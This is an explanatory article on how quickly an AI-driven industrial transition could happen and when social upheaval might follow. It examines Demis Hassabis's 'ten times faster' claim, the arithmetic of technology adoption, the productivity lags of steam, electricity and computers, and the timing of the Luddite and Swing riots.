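# How fast an AI-driven industrial transition could unfold, and when social upheaval might follow

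## What is being claimed about the speed of the AI transition?

An industrial transition is a period in which new technology changes how most of an economy produces goods and services, where people live, and how they earn a living. The standard example is the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Some AI researchers and economists think artificial intelligence could bring a transition at least as large and much faster. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, over a decade instead of a century. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work.

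### The "ten times" comparison

Hassabis has repeated the comparison for more than a year, with varying caution. In August 2025 he told The Guardian that the change would be "maybe 10 times faster", a remark repeated in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025). He left out the "maybe" in an April 2026 podcast interview, 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026). At Stanford in May he multiplied the two tens to get "a hundred X" and said this was probably an underestimate, according to the transcript that McDowell (2026) published. Two months later, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he put "perhaps" before both tens.

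Hassabis made all four statements as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He gave up that post in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*) and is now the laboratory's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The head of an AI company gains when investors believe that AI will remake the world, which is a reason to discount his numbers somewhat. Hassabis himself told the Stanford audience that some of the industry's messaging might have ulterior motives, such as fund-raising, and that some of his peers were "way too certain".

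The impact he describes includes cures for disease, clean energy, new materials, help with climate change, and a rise in productivity large enough that resources might stop limiting what people can do. It also includes disruption. In Versolexis' transcript of the podcast, he says that the Industrial Revolution caused "a huge amount of upheaval" along with its advances, that old jobs will disappear, and that in the past better ones have replaced them. He also expects philosophical trouble over where people will find meaning if machines do most of the thinking.

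He never says what would be ten times as large. One of the great gains he cites is in child mortality, which was about 40% before the Industrial Revolution. It is now below 1% in rich countries, so it can't fall there by ten times as much. For income, the claim can be read in two ways. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that the Industrial Revolution doubled average income over a century, which is growth of 0.7% a year. Ten times that gain within a decade would multiply income by eleven and need growth of about 27% a year. But "ten times the impact" could also mean ten doublings, which would require income to double every year. The "hundred X" is also ambiguous, because ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change *per year* but only ten times as much in total.

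It is also unclear when the decade starts. On the podcast, Hassabis described the coming of AGI as unfolding over ten years, which suggests that the decade starts around AGI's arrival. At Stanford, he told students that everything would change in the next ten years, which would mean it has already started. The comparison is best read as a rough statement of scale from someone close to the technology. Hassabis says he "sometimes" quantifies AGI this way and doesn't present the comparison as a measurement.

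Economists have made a similar claim without saying how much faster the transition would be. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a short statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that within days the list was nearing 2,000 names, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. In the text printed by Fortune (2026), the signatories hold that AI "may" become radically more powerful over ten years, and that this "could" drive a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution over "a vastly shorter time frame". Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, went further in his own name, saying that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI may give them only a few years. (Korinek is on leave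 from the University of Virginia to work at the AI company Anthropic, so he too has an interest in the matter.) Another organiser, Tom Cunningham of the AI research group METR, compared the profession's position to driving in fog. The direction of Hassabis's claim therefore has wide support among economists, but the factor of ten is his own estimate.

### Three speeds

It is also unclear whether "ten times the speed" refers to capability, adoption or social effects. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is the share of people, firms or tasks that use a technology at a given date. Social effects are what then happens to jobs, incomes, health and politics. People who argue about the pace of AI often switch between these meanings without noticing, and the delays between capability, adoption and social effects can be very long.

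AlphaFold, the DeepMind system behind Hassabis's Nobel Prize, shows that AI capability and adoption can advance much faster than the benefits reach people. Most drugs work by acting on proteins, and it helps to know a protein's three-dimensional shape. Working out a single shape in the laboratory used to take years, and five decades of such work had produced about 150,000 of them. AlphaFold predicts a shape in seconds, and DeepMind gave away its predictions for some 200 million proteins. Researchers adopted it quickly too, and by Hassabis's count three million of them in 190 countries use the results. But a patient with multiple sclerosis is still waiting for a better drug, because chemists have to design a compound that acts on the protein and check that it isn't toxic, doctors have to try it on volunteers in several rounds of clinical trials, and a regulator has to approve it.

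Harry Stebbings, the host of 20VC, suggested to Hassabis that it would be a decade before a patient benefited from AI-designed drugs. Hassabis agreed that trials take many years. He thinks regulators will let drug makers skip steps only after a few dozen AI-designed drugs have gone through the whole process, because only then can the models' predictions be compared with results in people. Better AI does little to shorten that wait, since the evidence has to come from patients.

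AI capability can also advance faster than adoption, creating a gap that AI researchers call "capability overhang". Hassabis told the Stanford students that the leading laboratories are so busy building tools that they have barely explored what today's tools can do. He also said he is "always a little bit astounded" when economists ask him where AI is in the GDP figures. But their question is fair, because a laboratory head who sees rapid progress in capability and an economist who sees little social effect in the national accounts can both be right in the same year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, for instance, reported in August 2026 that it had found no widespread displacement of workers, though the employment gap for young workers had widened.

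The social reaction can also come before the industrial change. Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, pointed out to Hassabis that Americans already express very negative views of AI in surveys. People can strike, vote or choose a different degree because of what they expect AI to do.

### The technologies, and what counts as upheaval

Most inventions spread without changing an economy much. The ones that change it a lot are general-purpose technologies, which are used in most industries, keep improving, and lead to further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. Hassabis calls AI "maybe *the* general purpose technology".

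An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on its own. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026) gives the example of an agent that would plan a week's holiday and make the bookings across twenty websites, where a chatbot would only answer a question about it. A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no driver in the car. An office can get an agent through a software update, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy and maintain cars and get permission to run them on public roads.

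AGI is harder to define. Hassabis's standard is higher than "nearly all cognitive work". He requires a system to have *all* the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so excelling in some fields is not enough. He describes current systems as "jagged" because they do astonishing things when a user puts a question one way but can fail at something elementary when the user rephrases it. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg said in September 2026 that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived. Someone with a looser definition could look at the same systems and disagree, so a forecast of AGI means little without a definition of the term.

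Social upheaval means large-scale disruption of work and politics. Its signs are mass job loss, strikes, riots, electoral revolt and emergency laws. Examples include layoffs across whole occupations and a wave of strikes that forces a government to change course. The term doesn't cover a round of layoffs at one company or a poll in which most people say they are worried.

### The arithmetic of adoption

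Of the three speeds, adoption is the easiest to put into a formula. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they run out of people who might still take them up. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

share = 1/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here t is the date, t0 is the date when adoption reaches one half, and k sets how steep the curve is. The ratio of users to non-users, share/(1 - share), equals e^(k(t - t0)), so it grows by the same percentage every year, and k determines that percentage.

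At 10% adoption there is one user for every nine non-users, a ratio of 1/9. At 90% the ratio is 9. Between the two dates it has to grow by a factor of 81, so if T is the number of years this takes, then e^(kT) = 81. Taking logarithms gives kT = ln 81 = 4.39, and so

T = 4.39/k

If a technology takes 80 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, k is 4.39/80, or about 0.055, and the ratio of users to non-users grows by 5% to 6% a year. If it takes 8 years, k is about 0.55 and the ratio grows by 73% a year. Speeding up adoption tenfold, as in Hassabis's comparison, means multiplying k by ten.

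The share rises fastest at the midpoint, by k/4 a year. The climb from 1% to 10%, when a technology is visible but still marginal, takes 2.40/k years.

| Time from 10% to 90% | k | Time from 1% to 10% | Growth at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 0.055 | 44 years | 1.4 percentage points a year |
| 15 years | 0.29 | 8 years | 7 percentage points a year |
| 8 years | 0.55 | 4.4 years | 14 percentage points a year |
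| 5 years | 0.88 | 2.7 years | 22 percentage points a year |

The third column is roughly the warning time, or how long people have to notice the technology and argue about it before one in ten uses it. It ranges from less than three years on the fastest curve to more than a generation on the slowest.

This formula assumes that everyone eventually adopts, but many technologies level off well short of that. Early figures can't show where adoption will stop. A technology that goes from 1% to 3% in two years fits the eight-year curve in the table, but it fits a curve that levels off at 15% almost as well, because the two look alike until growth begins to slow. The result also depends on who counts as a user, since the term can cover both a person who tried an AI agent once and a firm that has handed its accounts to one. AI also improves as it spreads, so people who adopt it in the last year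 of the curve get a far more capable system than the first users had. Most importantly, the curve describes only adoption, and job losses need not follow it. They may lag for years while firms work out how to use the technology, then come all at once in a recession.

### Five years or fifteen

Five years and fifteen can both seem "soon" compared with the Industrial Revolution, but they are very different for people who have to live through the change.

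In an occupation where people work for forty years and ages are evenly spread, three eighths of workers would reach retirement within fifteen years. If the occupation lost four fifths of its jobs over that period and hired nobody new, those retirements would cover a little under half of the cut. If it lost them over five years, only one eighth would retire, covering less than a sixth of the cut. The other workers whose jobs were cut would have to find new work in mid-career, at about the same time and many of them in the same towns. This is a deliberately harsh case, since adopting AI need not destroy jobs one for one. If the same loss were spread over eighty years, however, the occupation could shrink simply by hiring fewer young people, and nobody would need to lose a job.

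A child who starts school at five and leaves at eighteen spends thirteen years there. In fifteen years, a school system can therefore write a new curriculum, train some of its teachers in it and see one cohort most of the way through. In five years, it can do little more than change the final exams for pupils who have already picked their subjects. Hassabis still recommends mathematics and computer science to students, and thinks the advice will hold for at least the next ten years. That may reassure undergraduates somewhat, but a child who is five now will still be at school when those ten years end.

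Five years is about one term for a legislature. In Britain, where a parliament can last at most five years, the members in office when the job losses began would have to agree on what was happening, pass and fund a law, and see it work before the next election. Fifteen years leaves room for at least three elections, so if one government got it wrong, its successor could try something else. Hassabis says AI regulation is already too slow, and that rules from two years ago would almost certainly aim at the wrong thing. He has proposed a US standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews of the most advanced models and revise its tests perhaps every quarter. That might let safety testing keep up, but changes to unemployment insurance, pensions and taxes would still have to go through the legislature.

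## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to change the economy?

Counting from the usual starting dates, steam took about eighty years to clearly raise national productivity, electricity about forty, and computers about twenty-five. Productivity means output per worker or per hour of work. Economists use it to judge a technology's effect because a country can install many new machines and still produce little more than before.

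The table gives four dates for each technology. They come mostly from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) for steam, *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) for electricity, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) for computer use at work.

| | Invention | First commercial use | Majority use | First visible effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1712, Newcomen's engine; 1769, Watt's patent | 1712, pumping mines; 1776 for Watt's engine | 1830s, half of all installed power | 1830–50, with a peak in 1850–70 |
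| Electricity (US) | 1879, Edison's lamp | 1882, New York power station; 1883, first factory motor | By 1919, half of factory drive | 1920s |
| Computers (US) | 1940s; 1971, microprocessor | 1951, mainframes; 1977, personal computers | Between 1993 and 2003, half of workers | Late 1990s |

### Steam

Crafts estimated steam's effect by growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its causes. A technology contributes when workers get more of the equipment and when the industry that supplies or runs it becomes more efficient. Economists weight both contributions by the industry's size. In 1850–70, for example, British railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year and railway profits made up 2.1% of GDP. Multiplying the two gives 0.12 percentage points of growth a year. Railway efficiency rose by 3.5% a year and railway output was worth 4% of GDP, which gives another 0.14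 points. In total, railways added 0.26 points a year.

With factory engines and steamships included, steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–30. It then added 0.20 in 1830–50, 0.41 in 1850–70 and 0.31 in 1870–1910. Compounded over the 150 years, these gains raised output per worker by about 29%, nearly all of it after 1830. When the Luddites smashed stocking frames in 1811, steam was making almost no difference to national productivity.

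The delay came mainly from the engine. Watt's design burned 12.5 lb of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 lb in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 lb in the early twentieth. But they needed much stronger boilers, and Lancashire's mills had no economical version until the early 1840s. One horsepower of steam cost a typical mill £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

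A mill owner who kept a water wheel in 1820 was often making a sensible choice. Britain's water-power capacity kept growing for a century after Watt's steam engine patent, from 70,000 horsepower in 1760 to 230,000 in 1870. Early steamships used so much coal that they had little room for cargo, and in 1870 steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were still unprofitable. On land, almost half of Britain's steam power that year was in mining and cotton, and hardly any was in farming.

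Crafts's estimates leave out indirect gains, such as those from factories moving closer together, which he thinks were larger after 1850 than before. The estimates also depend on what counts as steam. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003), an earlier version of the same study, left out steamships and put the contribution for 1870–1910 at 0.21 points a year, a third lower than the published figure. Neither the missing gains nor the choice of what to count moves the peak to before 1850.

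### Electricity

Electric motors were useful much sooner than steam engines had been. The delay came from the factories.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. The whole system turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, production stopped in a room or the entire building.

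The first manufacturers to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and shafts. Power could now come from a distant dam, but the factory floor otherwise stayed the same.

The next step, from the 1890s, was "group drive". Engineers cut the long shafts into short ones and gave each its own motor, so a department could start and stop independently. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive typically used 20% to 25% less coal, but fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

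The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel above the floor, daylight could come in through the roof, and a firm could add a wing without stopping production in the old building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor at Columbia University, wrote that manufacturers using electric drive often reported output gains of 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

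Engineers therefore knew about the gains by 1901, but unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. Devine gives several reasons for the wait:

- Individual motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor, because each had to cope with its own machine's heaviest load.
- Toolmakers still built most machines to run from belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range.
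- Few factories could buy cheap power. In 1909 they generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, whereas ten years later they bought it from utilities for 57%.

Replacing equipment that still worked was also unprofitable, as David and Wright (1999) emphasise in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. A firm building a new plant could design it around unit drive, but a firm with a sound old building had good reason to wait until it wore out. One shoe factory in Maine was still running its line shafts in 1962.

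Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, by David and Wright's account, it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. In Devine's data, factory output rose 64% over that decade while hours worked fell 5%. Electrification therefore saved the most labour about forty years after the first factory motor.

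It is less certain how much of this surge came from electricity. In *The Dynamo & the Computer*, Paul David (1990) compared industries and linked about half of the acceleration to growth in motor capacity. David and Wright later identified expensive labour as a second cause. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more per hour, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully, keeping workers longer and reorganising jobs. So electricity's forty-year lag ended partly because labour became expensive, and the surge might have been weaker or later if labour had stayed cheap.

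### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes time. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why it can also make productivity figures look worse before they improve.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It buys a new machine and takes ten workers off production for a year to redesign the workflow and train the others. The firm now makes 90 units. It has also developed a better way of working, but statisticians don't count that as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. A few years later the reorganised firm makes 120 units with the same 100 workers, and measured productivity jumps. That jump overstates the improvement, because the statistics leave out the earlier investment that is helping to produce the extra units. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs over time, roughly in the shape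 of a J.

An asset that nobody records is hard to measure. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors inferred its size from stock prices, reasoning that investors will pay more for a firm with good software and well-organised staff than its buildings and machines are worth. After adjusting for the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. But stock prices also reflect monopoly power and optimism, so the estimate depends on how well their method separates these from the value of the hidden investment.

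Productivity in American factories fell and then recovered, which fits the pattern, but electricity can't have caused the early part of the fall. Devine's figures show output per unit of capital falling by half between 1879 and 1919, then recovering by 52% in the next ten years. Nearly half of the fall had happened by 1889, when motors supplied about 0.3% of the power that drove factory machinery. Computers present a similar timing problem, since Jovanovic and Rousseau note in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) that US productivity growth began to decline more than a decade before the microprocessor. The mechanism is plausible, but a dip in productivity is weak evidence that a boom will follow, because a technology that never raised productivity would produce the same dip.

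### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in his 1990 paper that an observer in 1900, about twenty years after the first power stations, would have found just as little sign of electricity in the figures. About twenty years had also passed since the microprocessor, so his comparison implied that economists should wait longer for computers to affect measured productivity.

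Growth in US output per hour outside farming soon picked up, from 1.36% a year in 1974–90 to 2.43% in 1996–2001. By estimates that Crafts took from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, information technology contributed 0.68 percentage points of the growth in the first period and 1.79 in the second. But productivity growth slowed again from the mid-2000s.

Crafts thought Solow's puzzle was misconceived. Computers contributed more to American growth in 1974–90 than steam had ever contributed to British growth, and he suggested that "the true paradox is that so much was expected of ICT" (information and communications technology). He had reached a similar view in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), which applied the same kind of calculation to steam, electricity and computers. Computers' contribution before 1990 was large by historical standards, but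 weak growth from other sources made it hard to see.

David also suggested why offices might change more slowly than factories had. When a steam engine or mill building wears out, its owner has to decide what to replace it with. Records, procedures and reporting lines don't wear out in the same way, so a company can put computers on every desk and still work in a way it designed for paper.

### Tractors and horses

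Steam, electricity and computers mostly changed the work people did. The tractor, by contrast, replaced almost all the draught animals that worked on farms, but this still took about half a century.

The Iowa inventor John Froelich built a working petrol tractor in 1892, and Henry Ford began mass production of a cheap one in 1917. According to the US farm census, about 4% of farms had a tractor in 1920, 14% in 1930, 23% in 1940 and 47% in 1950. Horses and mules on American farms peaked at around 26 million in the late 1910s. Tractors first outnumbered them in 1954, and by 1960 only about 3 million of the animals were left.

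Early tractors could plough a field, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing maize or cotton without crushing the plants. A farmer who bought one still had to keep and feed horses for the rest of the season, which removed much of the saving. International Harvester's Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do both jobs, but many farmers still had reason to wait. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argued that the slow spread of tractors can be explained without assuming that farmers were ignorant or stubborn. Tractors kept improving, and horses, which took much more labour to work with, became the more expensive choice only when farm wages rose.

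That makes two cases, with the factories of the 1920s, in which expensive labour helped an old invention spread.

### Do newer technologies spread faster?

Fitting a logistic curve to a technology's share at two dates gives an estimate of how long that share takes to rise from 10% to 90%, so steam, electricity and computers can be compared on the same scale.

| Technology and measure | Share at two dates | Time from 10% to 90% at that pace |
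|---|---|---|
| Steam, share of British power | 6% in 1760, 90% in 1870 | 98 years |
| Electric motors, share of US factory drive | 5% in 1899, 78% in 1929 | 31 years |
| Tractors, share of US farms | 4% in 1920, 47% in 1950 | 42 years |
| Computers, share of US workers using one | 25% in 1984, 56% in 2003 | 62 years |

These figures are rough. The figure for computers is probably too high, because the Census Bureau first asked about them in 1984, after the early growth in their use, and because some jobs may never need one. If the ceiling were 75% of workers, the climb from a tenth to nine tenths of that ceiling would take 47 years. The measures also differ, since a share of horsepower isn't the same as a share of workers. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that each new technology spreads faster than the last. It also shows how much Hassabis's factor of ten depends on which earlier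 technology is used for comparison. A technology that went from 10% to 90% in ten years would be spreading ten times as fast as steam did in Britain, but only three times as fast as electric motors did in American factories.

Jovanovic and Rousseau found that computers spread through American firms more slowly than electricity had, and through homes at about the same pace. This puzzled them because computers improved much faster. Relative to other prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computing power became about ten thousand times cheaper in four decades. One explanation they offer is that rapid improvement can delay adoption, because a firm may do well to wait if next year's computer will be much better and cheaper.

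*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010), however, found that countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention. The paper covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Records rarely show when a technology first reached a country, so the paper estimated the arrival date by fitting a model to the later growth in the technology's use. It also estimated that differences in adoption explain at least a quarter of the gap in income per person between countries.

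Comin and Hobijn's lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long most people there take to start using it. Comin and Mestieri later separated the two (*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, 2018) and found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, while falling further behind in how much they used them.

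The internet is the best evidence of acceleration within one country. By Esposito and Zhang's count, which starts from each technology's "first usable product", electric service took 26 years to reach about two fifths of American households, personal computers took 22 and internet access took only five. But the internet had a head start, because many of those households already owned a computer and nearly all had a telephone line. A technology that people can use on equipment they already have can spread much faster than one that needs its own wires, roads or buildings.

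### How much the dates matter

The lag between a new technology and its economic effect can change by decades depending on which year historians count from. If electricity began to affect productivity in 1919, the lag is 40 years from Edison's lamp in 1879 but only 25 from 1894, the year in which Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electric era. Some forecasters expect the whole AI transition to happen within 15 years, which is the difference between those two lags.

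The productivity boom that began in 1996 came 45 years after the first commercial mainframes, 25 years after the microprocessor and 19 years after the first mass-market personal computers. Changing the end date alters the lag even more. Computers already added more to growth in 1974–90 than steam did at its peak, and by that measure the lag from the microprocessor almost disappears. Steam's lag could be as long as 120 years, from Newcomen's first engine to the 1830s, or as short as ten, from the first economic high-pressure mill engines to the start of steam's peak in 1850.

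Jovanovic and Rousseau tried to make the choice less arbitrary by applying one rule to both electricity and computers. An era begins when the technology reaches a 1% share in the median industry and ends when adoption levels off. By this rule, the electricity era ran from 1894 to about 1929, and the computer era began in 1971 and had not ended when they wrote. Using a common rule is an improvement, but the 1% is a share of horsepower for electricity and of the capital stock for computers, and there is no reason why the two should be equivalent.

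Esposito and Zhang's newer timeline has a similar weakness. They find that the time from breakthrough to first usable product fell from fourteen years for electricity to six for computers. The fourteen years run from Edison's power station in 1882 to the transmission line from Niagara Falls in 1896. But Devine records that 250 of the inventor Frank Sprague's electric motors were already running in American cities by late 1886. Counting those as the first usable product would cut electricity's lag to four years, two fewer than for computers.

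## When did unrest break out in earlier transitions, and why then?

Britain's two great waves of machine-breaking began in 1811 and 1830, before steam had clearly raised national productivity. Both came long after the invention of the machines the rioters attacked, and both followed poor harvests. The machines help explain who rioted and where, but they explain the timing much less well.

| Unrest | Machine | Invented | Lag | How far the machine had spread |
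|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, Nottinghamshire, 1811 | Stocking frame | 1589 | 222 years | Standard equipment for generations |
| Luddites, Yorkshire, 1812 | Shearing frame | 1780s | About 25 years | Spreading through the woollen mills |
| Weavers, Lancashire, 1812 and 1826 | Power loom | 1785 | 27 and 41 years | About 2,400 looms in 1813 and 55,000 in 1829 |
| "Captain Swing", mainly southern and eastern England, 1830 | Threshing machine | 1786 | 44 years | Spreading faster since about 1810 |

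### The Luddites and the handloom weavers

The Luddites were textile workers who smashed machines, mostly at night, and signed threatening letters in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They began near Nottingham in March 1811 and destroyed about 1,000 stocking frames within a year. The stocking frame had been invented more than two centuries earlier, and the Nottinghamshire knitters earned their living on it. They objected to employers who paid less than the customary rates, hired untrained workers, and used wide frames to make sheets of fabric that were cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. They often spared the frames of employers who kept to the old terms.

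In Yorkshire, the croppers objected to the shearing frame itself. They trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears, a skilled and well-paid job that the frame could do with far less labour. They had spent years asking Parliament to enforce old laws against finishing cloth by machine, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. The attacks on Yorkshire mills began early in 1812.

Lancashire's handloom weavers attacked power-loom mills that April, when Britain had roughly one power loom for every hundred handlooms. According to *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020), the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 in 1850. In Crafts's figures, their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, because machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful while people still had to weave it by hand.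 By 1830 it was back to 75 pence.

The weavers' best year therefore came two decades after the invention of the power loom. Their pay then fell for years while the occupation stayed very large, so a count of jobs in 1820 would not have revealed the trouble. Power looms can't have started the fall, since hardly any were running. Weaving was easy to learn, and new workers kept entering the trade. In 1808, when Parliament rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers, thousands of them went on strike. The largest attack on power looms came in April 1826, after a banking panic had put many weavers out of work. The attackers destroyed more than 1,000 looms in a few days. Most of the job losses came later still, when many weavers had already turned to Chartism, the campaign to give working men the vote.

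Many historians put more weight on war and hunger than on machines in explaining the Luddite attacks of 1811. Britain had been fighting France for most of two decades, Napoleon had closed much of Europe to British goods, and the United States shut its ports to them early in 1811. Harvests were also poor, and wheat rose from about 75 shillings a quarter (roughly 220 kg) in 1807 to 126 shillings in 1812. The attacks died down after 1812 even though employers kept installing power looms and shearing frames, which suggests that machines were not the only cause. But the government had also sent some 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking a capital crime, so cheaper bread alone may not have ended the attacks.

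### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Historians have the same argument about the Swing riots, and here there is enough local evidence to test it. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and were named after "Captain Swing", the signature on threatening letters. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

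Threshing separates grain from its husks. Farm labourers did it by hand in winter, when there was little other work, and it brought in up to half their income for the season. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh five times as much, and a water-driven one ten times as much. Early machines were expensive and broke down often, so farmers bought few until after 1810.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) examined whether the riots broke out where there were threshing machines. There was no register of the machines, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, from January 1800 to July 1830, for advertisements that offered farms with a threshing machine or listed a manufacturer's customers. They added machines noted in the Board of Agriculture's county surveys, then compared the locations with a database of riots drawn from court records and newspapers.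 The study covered 9,674 parishes.

Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one. After adjusting for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other differences, Caprettini and Voth found that each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

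That comparison could understate the effect of machines on unrest if farmers avoided them where they feared their labourers, or overstate it if some other feature of a parish attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which riots could not change, to measure how much reason a parish had to mechanise. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay because it was hard to work, so parishes with heavy clay had less reason to adopt them.

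A parish with entirely heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives 6.4 extra riots for each extra machine, or 6.6 when comparing parishes within the same region.

The estimate of six riots per machine is probably far too high, because the newspapers missed most machines. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36, or about one in nine, had ever advertised one. If the newspapers recorded only one in nine machines everywhere, the real difference in machines between heavy and light soils was nine times as large as the recorded one, and each machine added about 0.7 riots, which is still more than twice the average for a parish.

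The method also assumes that soil affected rioting only through the machines. In support, Caprettini and Voth found no clear relation between heavy soil and either unrest before 1830 or spending on poor relief. The case is strong but not conclusive, because a misfortune that struck wheat-growing parishes specifically in 1830 could still produce the same pattern.

Caprettini and Voth found that machines were only a third as strongly associated with riots in parishes within 74 km of one of 15 manufacturing centres as in parishes farther away. This was presumably because a labourer who lost his winter work could leave for a nearby town. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed much of the common land, on which labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons use the simpler method without the soil data, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

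The older explanations still account for most of why the riots came in 1830 and not 1820: a wet spring and summer, a poor harvest, a strained system of poor relief, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Riots also spread from village to village, and parishes close to the first outbreak had more of them. The machines don't explain the date, but they help to explain why one parish rioted when another did not. The news from Paris can't explain that difference, because the whole country heard it.

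### The Engels' pause

Both waves came out of a long period in which British workers gained little from economic growth. The economic historian Robert Allen called this period the "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%.

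Allen argues that new technology made investment in mills, machines and towns more profitable. The return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. In his model, savings come out of property income, so profits had to grow before the country could pay for the investment that the technology required. Capital's share of national income rose from about 20% to over 40%. Wages began to rise in line with productivity around mid-century, once investment had caught up.

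Economic historians disagree about the size of the gap. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, while Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%. Allen replies that Clark's price index is faulty, and that even Clark's figures show a pause. Crafts kept Allen's wage series but used newer estimates of output. He found that output per worker rose by 38% over the same sixty years and real wages by about 21%, so wages still lagged behind output, but by much less.

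Crafts also disputes the claim that employers gained at the workers' expense. If a mill pays the same money wage for ten years while cloth gets cheaper and bread doesn't, the worker can buy no more bread, but the mill has to sell more cloth to pay him. Crafts therefore measured wages both ways. From 1770 to 1840, they rose 27% relative to the cost of living but 40% relative to the price of what Britain produced, close to the 44% rise in output per worker. Labour's share of national income was 61% in 1770 and 59% in 1840. Profits took a larger share, but mostly from landowners' rents.

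Allen and Crafts disagree about where the money went, but this matters less for the timing of unrest because both find that ordinary workers were not getting noticeably better off. Between 1800 and 1830, the decades of the Luddites and the Swing riots, real wages did not rise in Allen's figures and rose by 0.15% a year in Crafts's, which is less than 5% in thirty years.

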